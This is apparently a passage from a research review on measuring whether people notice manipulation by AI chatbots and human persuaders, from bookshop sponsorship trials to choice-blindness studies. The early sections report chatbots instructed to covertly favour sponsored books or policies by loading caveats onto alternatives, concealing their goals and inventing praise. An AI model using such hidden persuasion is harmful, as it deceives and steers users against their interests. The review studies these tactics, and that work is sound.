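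In the bookshop experiment, some coded tactics were associated with people's choices. Two researchers listed eleven tactics they found in sample conversations. Three AI models then checked every book description by a persuasive chatbot for these tactics, and the researchers counted a tactic only when all three models agreed. Superlatives and emotional language appeared 96 percentage points more often in descriptions of sponsored books than in those of other books. Almost everyone read such language, so it was useless for predicting who would choose a sponsored book.

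The best predictor of a sponsored choice was caution about the alternatives. The researchers estimated that a conversation in which the chatbot attached caveats to every unsponsored book and no sponsored ones was about 21 points more likely to end in a sponsored choice than one in which it attached them to both equally often, if the other tactics were the same. Flat, brief descriptions of the alternatives predicted sponsored choices almost as well. These are correlations, since the chatbots chose their own tactics and may have adapted them to the customer. Still, the coded tactics accounted for 57 per cent of the gap in sponsored choices between the open and concealed versions of the chatbot.

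Salvi and colleagues may have had more success than Akbulut and colleagues because their coders compared how the chatbot treated different books, while the policy judge looked for cues such as fear and guilt in a single reply. The need to compare books also helps explain why so few customers noticed anything. A warning that a novel starts slowly sounds candid, and the bias becomes visible only when someone sees that the chatbot warns about four books out of five and that the exception is always sponsored. Coders could check this against the sponsorship data, but customers would have had to track the warnings without knowing which books were sponsored.

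Coders and persuadees can disagree without either being careless. Coders found that the chatbot praised sponsored books more warmly in nearly every conversation, yet 77.7 per cent of customers in the main persuasion group reported no bias. The customers judged individual recommendations, which each looked reasonable, rather than the pattern across them that the coders assessed.

Participants' ratings and attitude change agreed on one point in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. People who discussed supplements rated the chatbot as less knowledgeable, helpful and engaging, and more repetitive, than people who discussed policy or investments did. The supplement chatbots also had the weakest effects compared with the cards, partly because the supplement cards were unusually persuasive. The investment chatbots had the greatest advantage over the cards, and users liked them better. Anyone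 who treated low ratings as a warning of manipulation would therefore have investigated supplements rather than investments.

### Whether the claims were true

Researchers can check whether a claim is true without relying on the persuadee's impressions or a coder's idea of manipulation. In the bookshop study, outright falsehoods, such as an invented award, appeared only about 3 points more often in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of other books. Plausible praise that the catalogue did not support, such as claims about a book's critical reception, appeared 43 points more often. Readers were no less satisfied with the persuasive chatbot than with the neutral one, but they had little chance to object because the researchers had asked them not to look the books up online and the survey had no question about whether the descriptions were true.

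In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, nearly four in five participants found the agent with psychological strategies helpful, even though it used fabricated information in 3.9 per cent of its replies about purchases. The agent also used many other tactics, so this doesn't show how participants would have rated the same advice without the fabrications.

Akbulut and colleagues cite large experiments on political persuasion by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in which the factual richness of a chatbot's replies mattered more than personalisation or the size of the model. Factual richness is different from accuracy, because a reply can be full of false statistics. Someone who does not know the subject cannot tell these from true ones, and both look like the reasons and evidence of rational persuasion. She might sincerely rate the chatbot as fair because it seemed to give her something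 to weigh. The ratings in these experiments cannot show how often this happens. To find out, researchers would have to fact-check the replies and compare the ratings of accurate and inaccurate chatbots.

A chatbot can manipulate people while saying only true things. The caveats about unsponsored books could all have been correct. In the policy experiment, one chatbot was told not to deceive people, but also to argue for one side without revealing its goal. It changed about as many opinions as the chatbot told to manipulate. Checking whether each sentence was true would not have caught what the chatbot left out.

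One way to account for omissions is to estimate what people would have thought after a fair discussion. In a deliberative poll, a cross-section of the public answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issues, puts questions to experts, and then answers the questionnaire again. The change in their answers estimates how informed discussion changes opinion. According to Shen and colleagues, Luke Hewitt and colleagues used such polls as a standard in *DeliberationBench*, a randomised experiment with 4,088 Americans and 65 policy proposals. AI models changed participants' opinions in broadly the same direction as the polls did.

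This standard separates movement towards a considered view from movement away from one, which attitude change alone cannot do. But it measures only where opinions end up, not how they got there. Suppose that deliberation raises support for a flood defence from 40 to 55 per cent, and a chatbot raises it to 55 by terrifying people with invented drownings. The chatbot would meet the standard, although its users would have good reason to complain about how it treated them. The standard is also of little use for personal decisions, since no poll can establish which novel someone should read or whether she should confront a friend.

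The table shows which measures agreed in each comparison. "Partly" means the measures pointed in the same direction but differed greatly in size or covered only part of the effect.

| Study | Comparison | Measures | Agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Chat persuasion and chat placement | Sponsored choices up 34.4 points; noticing up 11.7 | Partly |
| Salvi and colleagues | Concealed persuasion and chat placement | Sponsored choices up 13.8 points; no significant rise in noticing | No |
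| Salvi and colleagues | Persuasion with and without a label | No significant change in choices; noticing up 17.6 points with the label | No |
| Salvi and colleagues | Conversations with more and fewer caveats about other books | Coded caveats predicted sponsored choices | Partly |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Policy chatbots with and without instructions to manipulate | Cues in 30.3% and 8.8% of replies; no significant difference in attitude change | No |
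| Akbulut and colleagues | Supplements and other topics | Weakest effects; lowest ratings for helpfulness | Yes, but low ratings went with less influence |
| Shen and colleagues | Harmful and benign hidden aims | Coders saw manipulation in both; beliefs moved only for harmful aims | No |
| Sabour and colleagues | Manipulative and neutral agents, emotional scenarios | Harmful switches up 29.5 points; helpfulness almost equal | No |
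| Sabour and colleagues | Manipulative agents with and without strategies, purchases | Harmful switches almost equal; more comments about hidden motives with strategies | No, but few participants |
| Hewitt and colleagues | AI influence and deliberative polls | Opinions moved in broadly the same direction | Yes, on direction |

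## Noticing an influence attempt, and how researchers ask about it

A person who gives a chatbot a low manipulation rating may have noticed its attempt to influence her and thought it fair, or she may not have noticed it. Researchers can separate these cases by asking about noticing, which means reporting that an influence attempt took place, whether or not the person calls it manipulation. The experimenter knows whether there was an attempt, but the question is hard to ask well because it can alert people to an attempt they had missed, and people who did notice may not admit it.

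### The persuasion knowledge model

In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) describe how people learn about persuaders' aims and tactics and use that knowledge to cope with them. Much of the later research on noticing builds on their account. Suppose a shop assistant tells a customer that a coat makes her look taller. Her response can have three steps:

1. *Recognising a tactic.* She realises that the compliment is a sales technique. Friestad and Wright call this a "change of meaning", because a remark she would once have taken as friendly now looks like part of a sales pitch.
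2. *Inferring a motive.* She concludes that the assistant earns commission and wants her to buy.
3. *Coping.* She decides what to do about it. She may ignore the compliment, ask a friend, leave the shop, or buy the coat because she likes it anyway.

People can cope with a persuasion attempt without resisting it. *Beyond Skepticism* (2017) reports four studies which found that people who use their persuasion knowledge can end up finding a persuader more credible. A researcher therefore can't infer whether a customer noticed a tactic from whether she bought the product.

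People can also recognise an advertisement without understanding that it is meant to persuade them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) pooled studies of labels such as "This program contains product placement", and found a correlation of only 0.34 between recognising advertising and understanding its persuasive purpose. In the paper's statistical model, recognition helped people remember the brand but had no significant overall effect on how much they liked it. Understanding reduced liking by about a third of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of understanding. The model assumes that understanding affects liking, although people who already dislike a brand may be quicker to recognise that its advertising is meant to persuade. Even so, people's answers to "Was this an advertisement?" are a poor guide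 to their answers to "Was it trying to persuade you?", and vice versa.

Margaret Campbell, who devised the scale of inferred manipulative intent, later studied when people use their persuasion knowledge. *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge* (Campbell and Kirmani, 2000) compares customers busy dealing with a salesperson with observers who had nothing else to do. When the salesperson's ulterior motive came easily to mind, both groups took it into account. When the motive was less obvious, the busy customers judged the salesperson more sincere than the observers did.

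A chatbot user is like the busy customer. She has to read each reply, think about her own problem and type an answer, while a coder with the transcript can focus entirely on what the chatbot is doing. Persuadees and coders may therefore disagree partly because their tasks differ, even if they have the same idea of manipulation.

### Advertisements that look like news

Native advertising is paid content that looks like a publisher's own articles. It is a convenient way to test whether people notice an influence attempt, because whether an article is an advertisement is a matter of fact. The University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize* describes two experiments with such articles by Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans. In the first, only 17 of 242 readers (7 per cent) identified the paid article as advertising. Readers were seven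 times more likely to do so when the label said "advertising" or "sponsored content" than when it used a phrase such as "brand voice".

The second experiment tracked readers' eyes. When the label was at the top of the page, 40 per cent of readers looked at it, compared with 60 per cent when it was at the bottom and 90 per cent when it was in the middle. Yet only 17 per cent of all readers identified the article as advertising, so many must have looked at the label without concluding that the article was an advertisement.

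*Native Advertising in a Mobile Era* (Amazeen, 2021) used a more careful series of questions. Amazeen showed 565 people an article about mobile banking or ice cream under the masthead of the *New York Times*. Some versions named a corporate sponsor, and others carried a reporter's byline above the same text. Participants wrote down what they had thought while reading and, after an unrelated task, said whether they remembered any advertising on the page, where it was and how they knew. Two coders judged from these answers that 20 per cent of those who read the sponsored version had recognised the article as an advertisement, compared with 2 per cent of those who read the version with a byline. In a second experiment with 82 students, the figures were 22 per cent and zero.

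Amazeen randomly assigned the students to read on a phone or a computer. About 5 per cent of phone users and 23 per cent of computer users recognised the advertisement. This fits the idea that a small screen leaves less attention to spare, though the difference amounts to about eight people. Amazeen also reports that 28 per cent of students told to read carefully recognised it, compared with 8 per cent of the rest. But the rest included everyone who had read the version with a byline and so had no advertisement to recognise. Without them, the published percentages imply that about 4 of 26 students, or 15 per cent, recognised the advertisement, and the remaining gap could easily be due to chance.

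Amazeen concludes from earlier research that generally fewer than one person in four can tell covert advertisements from news. Boerman and Van Reijmersdal reviewed 21 studies in *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising* and found that people seldom notice disclosures, but that those who do start to use their persuasion knowledge. In a later review, Wojdynski and Evans (2020) propose that readers can recognise a covert advertisement either from its label or from features of the message and its setting. A chatbot with a hidden aim usually has no label, so the person talking to it has to detect that aim from the messages alone.

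### Questions that nobody took for persuasion

Asking people whether they intend to do something can make them more likely to do it. In a 1980 study by Steven Sherman, 4 per cent of people asked to give three hours to a cancer charity agreed. Among those who had earlier predicted whether they would volunteer, 31 per cent agreed. Williams, Fitzsimons and Block suspected that such questions work because people don't regard them as persuasion and so have no reason to resist (*When Consumers Do Not Recognize “Benign” Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts*, 2004).

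In the first experiment, researchers asked students how likely they were to floss their teeth, or to eat fatty foods, in the next week. Some versions of the question named a sponsor, either a professional body such as the American Dental Association or an invented trade group such as the "Association of Dental Products Manufacturers". A week later, the students reported what they had done. Other students rated, from 1 to 7, how much each version seemed intended to persuade them.

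| Version of the question | Seemed intended to persuade (1–7) | Times flossed | Times ate fatty food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not asked | – | 6.41 | 4.33 |
| No sponsor | 2.43 | 10.00 | 1.95 |
| Professional body | 3.20 | 8.30 | 2.85 |
| Trade group | 5.89 | 1.75 | 3.74 |

The question increased flossing and reduced fatty food consumption the most when it seemed least like persuasion. When a trade group asked about flossing, students reported flossing much less than students who weren't asked, so suspicion reversed the effect. Because these are self-reports, some of the difference may reflect what annoyed students chose to report rather than how often they flossed.

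The third experiment measured real choices. After answering a question about fatty foods or something else, students went to another room and chose between chocolate chip cookies and rice cakes. Among those who could give the question their full attention, 83 per cent of those asked about something else took cookies, compared with 37 per cent of those asked about fatty foods with no sponsor named. When the "Organic Food Growers of America" sponsored the question about fatty foods, 78 per cent took cookies. The sponsor's name did not have this effect on students who had to count their own blinks while answering, and only 40 per cent of them took cookies. In a small pretest, blink-counters recognised the sponsor's name afterwards almost as often as other students did (79 and 86 per cent). They apparently noticed who was asking without working out why, which fits Campbell and Kirmani's finding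 about attention.

Williams and colleagues also measured suspicion without asking about it. The students classified words on a screen as good or bad, including "suspicious", "manipulate" and "coerce". Among students who had given the question their full attention, those who saw the sponsor's name averaged 0.94 seconds on these three words, compared with 1.12 seconds for those who saw no sponsor. This suggests that the students who saw the name already had manipulation in mind. Participants can't easily hide such a reaction, or learn from the task what the researchers hope to find. But reaction times vary too much from person to person to show whether a particular student was suspicious.

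In the last experiment, some students read a summary of research on intention questions before the researchers asked whether they would join Teach for America, a volunteering programme. Of these students, 13 per cent then requested more information about the programme, compared with 34 per cent of those who had read about something else before the question and 11 per cent of those who were not asked. They rated the question's persuasive intent at 5.24 out of 7 on average, against 1.77 for the uninformed students who answered it. They had learned from the summary to see an ordinary question as a tactic, but they had also learned what the researchers were studying, and some may have held back for that reason.

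A student who saw no persuasive purpose in the plain question about flossing was not exactly wrong, since the question mentioned nobody with an interest in whether she flossed. She would be wrong only if she concluded that the question had no effect on her. People can therefore judge a persuader's intentions correctly and still not notice that they were influenced.

### Fifty-three people's moral judgments

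Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* that people's moral judgments shifted while they remained unaware of the persuasive intent. The researchers recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong, who rated eight actions, such as a manager promoting a relative who had performed poorly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating each action, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated it again.

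For four of the actions, the chatbot discussed the case and tried to change the participant's rating without saying so. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. For the other four, a second chatbot talked about harmless topics, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. Among the 47 people who also completed a follow-up two weeks later, ratings that the first chatbot tried to lower fell from 7.48 to 6.98 on average. For the 26 who had also given low ratings, those that it tried to raise rose from 3.19 to 4.44. Ratings of the other four actions hardly changed.

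The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because the study was small. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a less extreme one next time anyway, and this chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, so some of the change may have happened without it. When Teng and colleagues compared only actions with similar starting ratings, the immediate effects remained, though the one for leniency was only just significant (*p* = .045). Nobody discussed the actions with an honest chatbot, so some of the change may also have come from thinking about the case for five minutes.

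The evidence for unawareness is weaker still. Participants rated how likable and how convincing each chatbot was, and neither rating differed significantly between the persuasive chatbot and the harmless one. Teng and colleagues infer that participants didn't notice the influence, but they report no question about whether the chatbot had tried to change anyone's mind, so how many participants noticed is unknown. A participant may have recognised the attempt and still liked the chatbot, as a customer may like a shop assistant who is obviously selling. It is also unclear what "convincing" means in a conversation about pets, and a difference that isn't significant among 53 people could still be real.

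### Funnel debriefing and suspicion probes

Teng and colleagues could have asked participants whether they had noticed the chatbot trying to change their moral views, but such a blunt question gives away the answer. Psychologists often use *funnel debriefing* instead, a series of questions that starts open and becomes more specific. If a chatbot had secretly promoted one of four pension funds, an interviewer might ask:

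1. What do you think this study was about?
2. Did anything about the conversation seem odd to you?
3. What do you think the chatbot was trying to do?
4. Did it seem to favour one of the funds? If so, which one, and when did you first think so?
5. We told some chatbots to promote a particular fund. Do you think yours was one of them?

Participants answer each question before they see the next, and they can't go back. If someone answers the first question by saying the study was about whether a chatbot could push her into the green fund, she has almost certainly noticed the attempt. If she mentions it only at the fifth question, she may have noticed it, or she may be agreeing with the interviewer. Asking her to name the fund helps separate these cases, since a person who is guessing will be right about a quarter of the time. Amazeen's questions worked in a similar way, and in the book-choice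 experiment, participants who said they had noticed bias had to pick out the books it favoured.

The later questions in the funnel are *suspicion probes*, which ask whether participants suspected a deception or guessed what the researchers were testing. Experimenters in other fields often exclude participants who did. In a study of manipulation, this can distort the result. Suppose the chatbot persuades 40 people out of 100, and 30 others recognise what it is doing and refuse. Excluding those 30 raises the chatbot's success rate from 40 per cent to 57 per cent (40 out of 70). A neutral chatbot arouses less suspicion, so its group loses fewer people, and the comparison makes the manipulative chatbot look more effective than it was.

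### Hidden knowledge and suggested answers

Participants don't always tell the interviewer what they know. The psychiatrist Martin Orne argued in 1962 that people in experiments often try to be helpful and look for cues about what the researcher hopes to find. He called these cues demand characteristics. A helpful participant who has guessed what the researcher is hiding may keep it to herself to avoid spoiling the data. She may also fear losing her payment, or feel embarrassed that she saw the trick and went along with it.

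Researchers can test whether participants admit to knowing about a deception by telling them about it beforehand and questioning them afterwards. Stephen Golding and Edward Lichtenstein did this in 1970, and many of the participants who knew about the deception did not admit it. Ginette Blackhart and colleagues found a similar reluctance in 2012. Austin Lee Nichols and Jon Maner showed in 2008 that thinking they know a study's hypothesis can also affect how participants behave. When someone posing as a fellow participant told people the supposed hypothesis, they tended to act in ways that confirmed it.

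The opposite error occurs when the question creates the suspicion. A participant who thought nothing of the chatbot's enthusiasm may reconsider it once the interviewer asks whether the chatbot was biased, and then report her new opinion as something she noticed at the time. Prompts can also make people suspicious of advertising. According to *Vigilant Against Manipulation*, people who focus on possible gains are normally less alert to manipulative advertising than people who focus on avoiding losses, but the two groups react much alike once researchers prompt the first to be suspicious.

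A little algebra shows how both errors affect the results. Let *n* be the share of people who really noticed, *h* the share of those who say so, and *f* the share of the others who say yes anyway. The share of people who answer yes is then

*y* = *nh* + (1 − *n*)*f*, which gives *n* = (*y* − *f*)/(*h* − *f*).

Researchers can estimate *f* from a control group that had nothing to notice. In Amazeen's first experiment, *y* was 0.20 and *f* was 0.02. If everyone who noticed the advertisement said so, *h* is 1 and about 18 per cent noticed. If only half of them said so, about 38 per cent noticed (0.18/0.48). If a more leading question had drawn a yes from 45 per cent of people who saw the advertisement and 30 per cent of the control group, then with *h* equal to 1, about 21 per cent would have noticed (0.15/0.70). That is only slightly more than the 18 per cent in Amazeen's experiment, even though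 the share saying yes would have more than doubled.

A control group corrects for suggestion but not for concealment, because people who faced no influence attempt have none to conceal. To estimate *h*, researchers have to tell some participants about the influence attempt in advance, as Golding and Lichtenstein did. This gives only a rough estimate, since a person may find it easier to admit that she noticed the attempt herself than that another participant told her about it.

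### What a sound measure of awareness requires

In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) question much of the evidence that people's decisions are influenced without their awareness. They argue that researchers have often used measures that miss awareness, and they set out four criteria for a good one:

- *Reliability:* things that don't affect the behaviour, such as the wish to please the researcher, shouldn't affect the measure either.
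- *Relevance:* it should ask only about the information that actually affected the behaviour.
- *Immediacy:* it should come during the behaviour or as soon as possible afterwards, before people forget.
- *Sensitivity:* it should give people the best possible conditions for recalling what they knew, including the cues they had at the time.

In *The Problem of the Null in the Verification of Unconscious Cognition*, Uhlmann summarises the argument as a general pattern in which researchers find more awareness when they improve their measures of it. A report that people failed to notice something should therefore meet a higher standard than a report that they noticed it.

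Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked participants how far they agreed that their conversation partner had tried to manipulate them. This question is typical of the AI experiments, and it falls short on all four criteria. It is unreliable because the answer depends partly on how willing a participant is to make an accusation, which may have nothing to do with whether the chatbot changed their mind about the policy.

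Random error also puts some people who noticed into the "unaware" group. Suppose that 50 people out of 100 notice the chatbot's aim and change their opinions by 10 points, while the other 50 neither notice nor change. If 20 of those who noticed say that they didn't, the apparently unaware group has 70 members and an average change of 2.9 points. The researcher would report an unnoticed influence that never happened. If those who noticed had resisted and the others had moved by 10 points, the same error would reduce the measured unnoticed influence from 10 points to 7.1. *Progressing, not regressing* reports that only four of 18 experiments on unconscious processing had awareness measures that reached the usual reliability threshold of 0.7. Those experiments measured awareness over repeated trials, and a single question at the end of a chat is unlikely to be more reliable.

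The question about manipulation also fails on relevance. Suppose a participant changes her mind because the chatbot gave her six arguments for a policy and none against. She may have noticed the imbalance and thought it normal for a campaign. She would disagree that the chatbot tried to manipulate her, although she was fully aware of what changed her mind. A relevant question would be whether the chatbot presented both sides equally.

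Immediate reports are harder to get. Participants asked at the end of a conversation may have forgotten a suspicion they had earlier, but asking during the conversation may make them suspicious for the rest of it. Researchers could interrupt a randomly chosen half of the participants with the question, then compare how many in each half report noticing an influence attempt and how much their opinions change.

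To improve sensitivity, a researcher could show participants the transcript again and ask them to mark any message where they had felt the chatbot was pushing them. This restores the cues they had at the time, but it also lets them study the messages at leisure, as a coder would, so they may notice a tactic for the first time and believe they remember it. *Non-conscious processes in changing health-related behaviour* describes a check that John Bargh and Tanya Chartrand recommend after funnel debriefing, which is to test whether people can recognise what they saw and tell it apart from similar material. For a chatbot, this might mean asking participants to pick its real messages from a set that includes more neutral versions. According to the article, though, such tests would probably not suit real-world interventions that combine many different stimuli. A participant might remember every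 message without having noticed the pattern across them.

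## Knowing that one's mind changed, and why

To report influence accurately, a persuadee would have to know that her attitude changed, what changed it, and whether that was a good reason to change. Suppose she is deciding whether to move her father into a care home. A chatbot with a hidden interest in the home quotes a favourable inspection report and also hints that her father will fall down the stairs if she waits. Her support for the move rises from 30 to 60 out of 100. Afterwards, she might forget that she had leaned against the move. She might remember, but credit the inspection report when the hint about the stairs changed her mind. Or she might know that fear of a fall changed her mind, but wrongly think the fear was well founded. Any of these mistakes could keep her from reporting manipulation.

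### Remembering an earlier opinion

In an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell (1970), people wrote an essay against their own view. In experiments of this type, those who feel they wrote the essay freely tend to move towards the view they argued for. Bem and McConnell had measured the participants' attitudes a week earlier, and after the essay they asked them what those attitudes had been. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports that the control group remembered accurately, but people whose attitudes had shifted said they had held their new attitudes all along.

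George Goethals and Richard Reckman (1973) found a more striking result, which Nisbett and Wilson also describe. They asked high school students for their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing, the practice of taking children to schools in other areas to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, they put students who agreed with each other about busing into groups of three. A fourth student, secretly working for the researchers, argued persistently for the other side. Afterwards, the opponents of busing had become much more moderate, and most of the supporters had turned against it.

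Goethals and Reckman then asked the students to recall their original answers and warned that they would check the students' accuracy. Students in the control group recalled their answers accurately. The former supporters, on average, remembered having opposed the policy, and more firmly than the original opponents remembered opposing it. No student said that the discussion had changed his or her position. Some may have been embarrassed to admit that a classmate had persuaded them, but the warning gave them a reason to be accurate.

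Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, used a text instead of a classmate. At the start of a semester, psychology students rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. The researchers invited only those with a clear opinion, and 128 of them took part 7 to 11 weeks later. Each was randomly assigned to read about 1,900 words of research evidence that either supported or contradicted their belief. They then rated the claim again, handed in the sheet, and on a new sheet circled the number they thought they had chosen at the start of the semester. A second experiment with 117 students used much the same procedure.

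In the table, 1 is the most extreme form of a student's original belief, whichever side it was on, and 9 is the opposite extreme.

| Experiment and text | Original belief | Belief after reading | Original belief as recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, text contradicted belief | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| First, text supported belief | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Second, text contradicted belief | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
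| Second, text supported belief | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

In the first experiment, students whose text contradicted them moved by 1.79 points, but their new belief was only 0.44 points from the one they remembered. A researcher who relied on their memories would have missed three quarters of the change. Comparing these students with those whose text supported them removes the usual drift of extreme ratings towards the middle. The contradicting text moved beliefs 1.37 points more than the supporting text did, but the difference was only about a third as large when measured from the beliefs students remembered. In the second experiment, it was 38 per cent as large.

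Few people could remember a number they circled two months ago, so most of the students probably had to work it out. The psychologist Michael Ross proposed in 1989 that people do this by starting from their present attitude and asking themselves whether such attitudes usually change. On this theory, a student who assumes her views on raising children are stable would mistake her present opinion for her old one, and someone who expects to have changed would remember too large a change. Reading carefully doesn't seem to help, since students who recognised more sentences from the text, or could list more of its evidence, recalled their earlier beliefs no better than the others.

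Wolfe and Williams point out that people cannot accurately answer the question "Did this change your mind?" without remembering their earlier attitude. As an example, they cite experiments in which people who read evidence on both sides of a controversy often say that their opinions have become more extreme, though ratings from before and after tend not to show it.

### Explaining the change

A person who remembers her old opinion still has to work out why she gave it up. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people infer the cause from what would plausibly lead someone to the new opinion, then report it as if they had observed it.

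Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this in an experiment with women who read a long application file for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The researchers independently varied whether the file mentioned that the applicant was attractive, had an outstanding academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated how much they liked the applicant and how intelligent, flexible and sympathetic to clients she seemed. They then said how each fact had affected each rating.

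Nisbett and Bellows could calculate a fact's actual average effect by comparing readers who had received it with readers who had not. They also asked observers who had never seen a file how, for example, learning that someone was attractive would affect their liking for her.

| Judgment | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
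|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers correctly reported what had affected their judgments of intelligence, but the observers also guessed correctly, presumably because everyone knows that a good academic record suggests intelligence. On the other judgments, the readers' reports had little to do with the actual effects but still closely matched the observers' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups drew on the same common beliefs about what influences people. They accept that such reports are often right, which happens when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. But they would say a person was aware of a cause only if her report was more accurate than an outsider's guess.

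In a 1978 reply, the psychologists Smith and Miller argued that the theory could not be falsified and that it never defined the mental processes people supposedly cannot report. They also objected that it defined causes in a way that participants could not detect, since a woman who reads one file cannot compare herself with women who read a different one. They reanalysed the data from the job application experiment and found clear evidence that the readers did have access to their own mental processes.

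The correlations in the table are also weaker evidence than they look. Each is based on average answers about only five facts, so the low ones are very imprecise. Averaging can also hide accurate individual reports. If the spilled coffee made half the readers like the applicant more and half like her less, and every reader reported their own change correctly, the average effect and the average report would both be close to zero.

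The match with the observers is also ambiguous, as *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues. A driver and her passenger will both say that she braked because the light turned red, but the passenger's ability to guess the reason doesn't show that the driver was guessing too.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980) offered a way to tell good reports from bad ones. On their account, people can report the thoughts they are attending to, or have just had, so thinking aloud while solving a problem provides useful data. Mistakes arise when an interviewer later asks people about something they never attended to, because they then have to infer an answer. A persuadee who thinks aloud might say "that worries me" when the chatbot mentions the stairs. This would be good evidence that she was worried, but not that the worry changed her mind.

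Newell and Shanks criticise a better-known demonstration from the 1977 article. Passers-by in a shop judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings, and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of the 52 people mentioned position, and almost all denied its influence when asked. Newell and Shanks object that position may have been correlated with the choice without being what people based it on, so the question about position failed their test of relevance. Nisbett and Wilson themselves suspected that people looked from left to right and put off choosing until they had seen the later pairs. If so, a shopper could truthfully deny that she chose a pair *because* it was on the right. The interviewer should have asked how she compared the pairs.

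Other psychologists thought that Newell and Shanks took their scepticism too far. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) agree that research has not established an "intelligent" unconscious that makes people's decisions, but warn against concluding that unconscious influences don't exist. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept the criticism of the awareness measures but still think that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence.

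The claim that people have no access to the causes of their judgments is therefore unproven. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that people tend to overlook causes that seem implausible or are hard to notice, and to name plausible ones instead. Nisbett and Wilson expected the overlooked causes to include the order in which people see things and events that did not happen. A chatbot can use both, by listing sponsored books first or by leaving out every argument against a policy, and its user will probably attribute her choice to something it said.

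### Reasons for an answer nobody gave

People can produce arguments for opinions they never expressed, so the sound argument a persuadee gives for her new opinion may not be the reason she changed her mind. Psychologists in Sweden have studied this through *choice blindness*, the tendency to accept a choice or answer as one's own when someone has secretly swapped it for the real one.

In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) approached voters shortly before the Swedish general election of 2010. Participants marked on a scale which of two coalitions they intended to vote for, and then how far they agreed with 12 statements, such as that petrol taxes should rise. Meanwhile, the experimenter secretly filled in a second set of answers that favoured the other coalition and stuck it over the original. The 113 people who received altered answers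 then had to explain some of them, so someone who had wanted higher petrol taxes might have to explain why she wanted lower ones.

The researchers altered 6.8 answers per person on average, by about 36 points out of 100. Participants explained about four of these and corrected only 22 per cent of the ones they explained, each time saying that they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. The experimenter then added up the answers to show which coalition each person favoured. For 92 per cent of participants, the total contradicted their original position, and all of them accepted the total as their own. Only one person said she suspected that the researchers had tampered with her answers.

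Voting intentions then moved by 15.9 points towards the false total, compared with 1.7 points towards the true total in a control group. The article's figure of 48 per cent willing to consider switching sides is generous, because it includes 12 per cent who were undecided both before and after. Ten per cent switched from firm support for one coalition to firm support for the other.

Some participants may have defended the altered answers out of politeness or to avoid looking inconsistent. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) therefore tested whether the effect lasted. In the first experiment, 140 students answered a survey on a tablet, then reviewed four of their answers, two of which the software had moved to the other side of the scale. Half the students only confirmed each answer, and the others also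 explained it. The students corrected 48 per cent of the altered answers.

A few minutes later, ratings had moved 12.8 points further towards the false answer on altered questions than towards the opposite side on unaltered ones. After a week the difference was 4.6 points. Politeness to the experimenter is unlikely to explain the shift, since some of it lasted a week. Where students had accepted a false answer, 41 per cent of their ratings after a week were on its side of the scale. For unaltered questions, 12 per cent had crossed the middle.

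Strandberg and colleagues also report that accepted answers had an effect about 10 points larger in the first follow-up when students had argued for them. This suggests that people can talk themselves into an opinion, a form of self-justification. However, the students determined which answers were accepted, and those who had to explain their answers corrected slightly more of them, so the false answers they left uncorrected may have concerned opinions they held only weakly. Across all altered answers, explaining added 3 points, which could be due to chance. According to the article's abstract, a second experiment with 232 people fully replicated the findings.

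People catch more of the changes in some studies than in others. In *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 118 participants corrected 58.4 per cent of the altered answers. They were more likely to correct an answer if their original opinion was extreme, but their commitment to the opinion and their political awareness made no detectable difference. The procedure probably also matters. The tablet in the 2018 study had a button for changing an answer, and the experimenter pointed it out to anyone who hesitated.

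The arguments a persuadee gives for her opinion are therefore poor evidence of how she came to hold it, though they may still be good arguments. A voter whom a researcher has tricked into defending lower petrol taxes might think of people in the countryside who have no bus service, and she could reasonably take that seriously. To find out whether someone changed her mind for a good reason, researchers have to ask both whether the argument is sound and whether it persuaded her.

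### Recording the earlier attitude

Researchers can avoid memory errors by recording the attitude before the conversation and calculating the change themselves, as Smith, Eslami and colleagues did in their chatbot experiment. If the woman in the care home example says she always favoured the move, her earlier rating of 30 would show that she didn't. They can also show her that rating and ask what she makes of it. They have to be sure it is correct, since the choice blindness experiments suggest that she might accept a false one.

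An early question can also affect the result by revealing what the study is about or by making people stick to their first answer to seem consistent. Wolfe and Williams reduced this risk by placing the question in a survey on many topics, weeks before the experiment. Goethals and Reckman asked about 29 other issues at the same time and used a different type of scale afterwards. Researchers can also ask only a random half of the participants beforehand and check whether the two halves end up with different attitudes.

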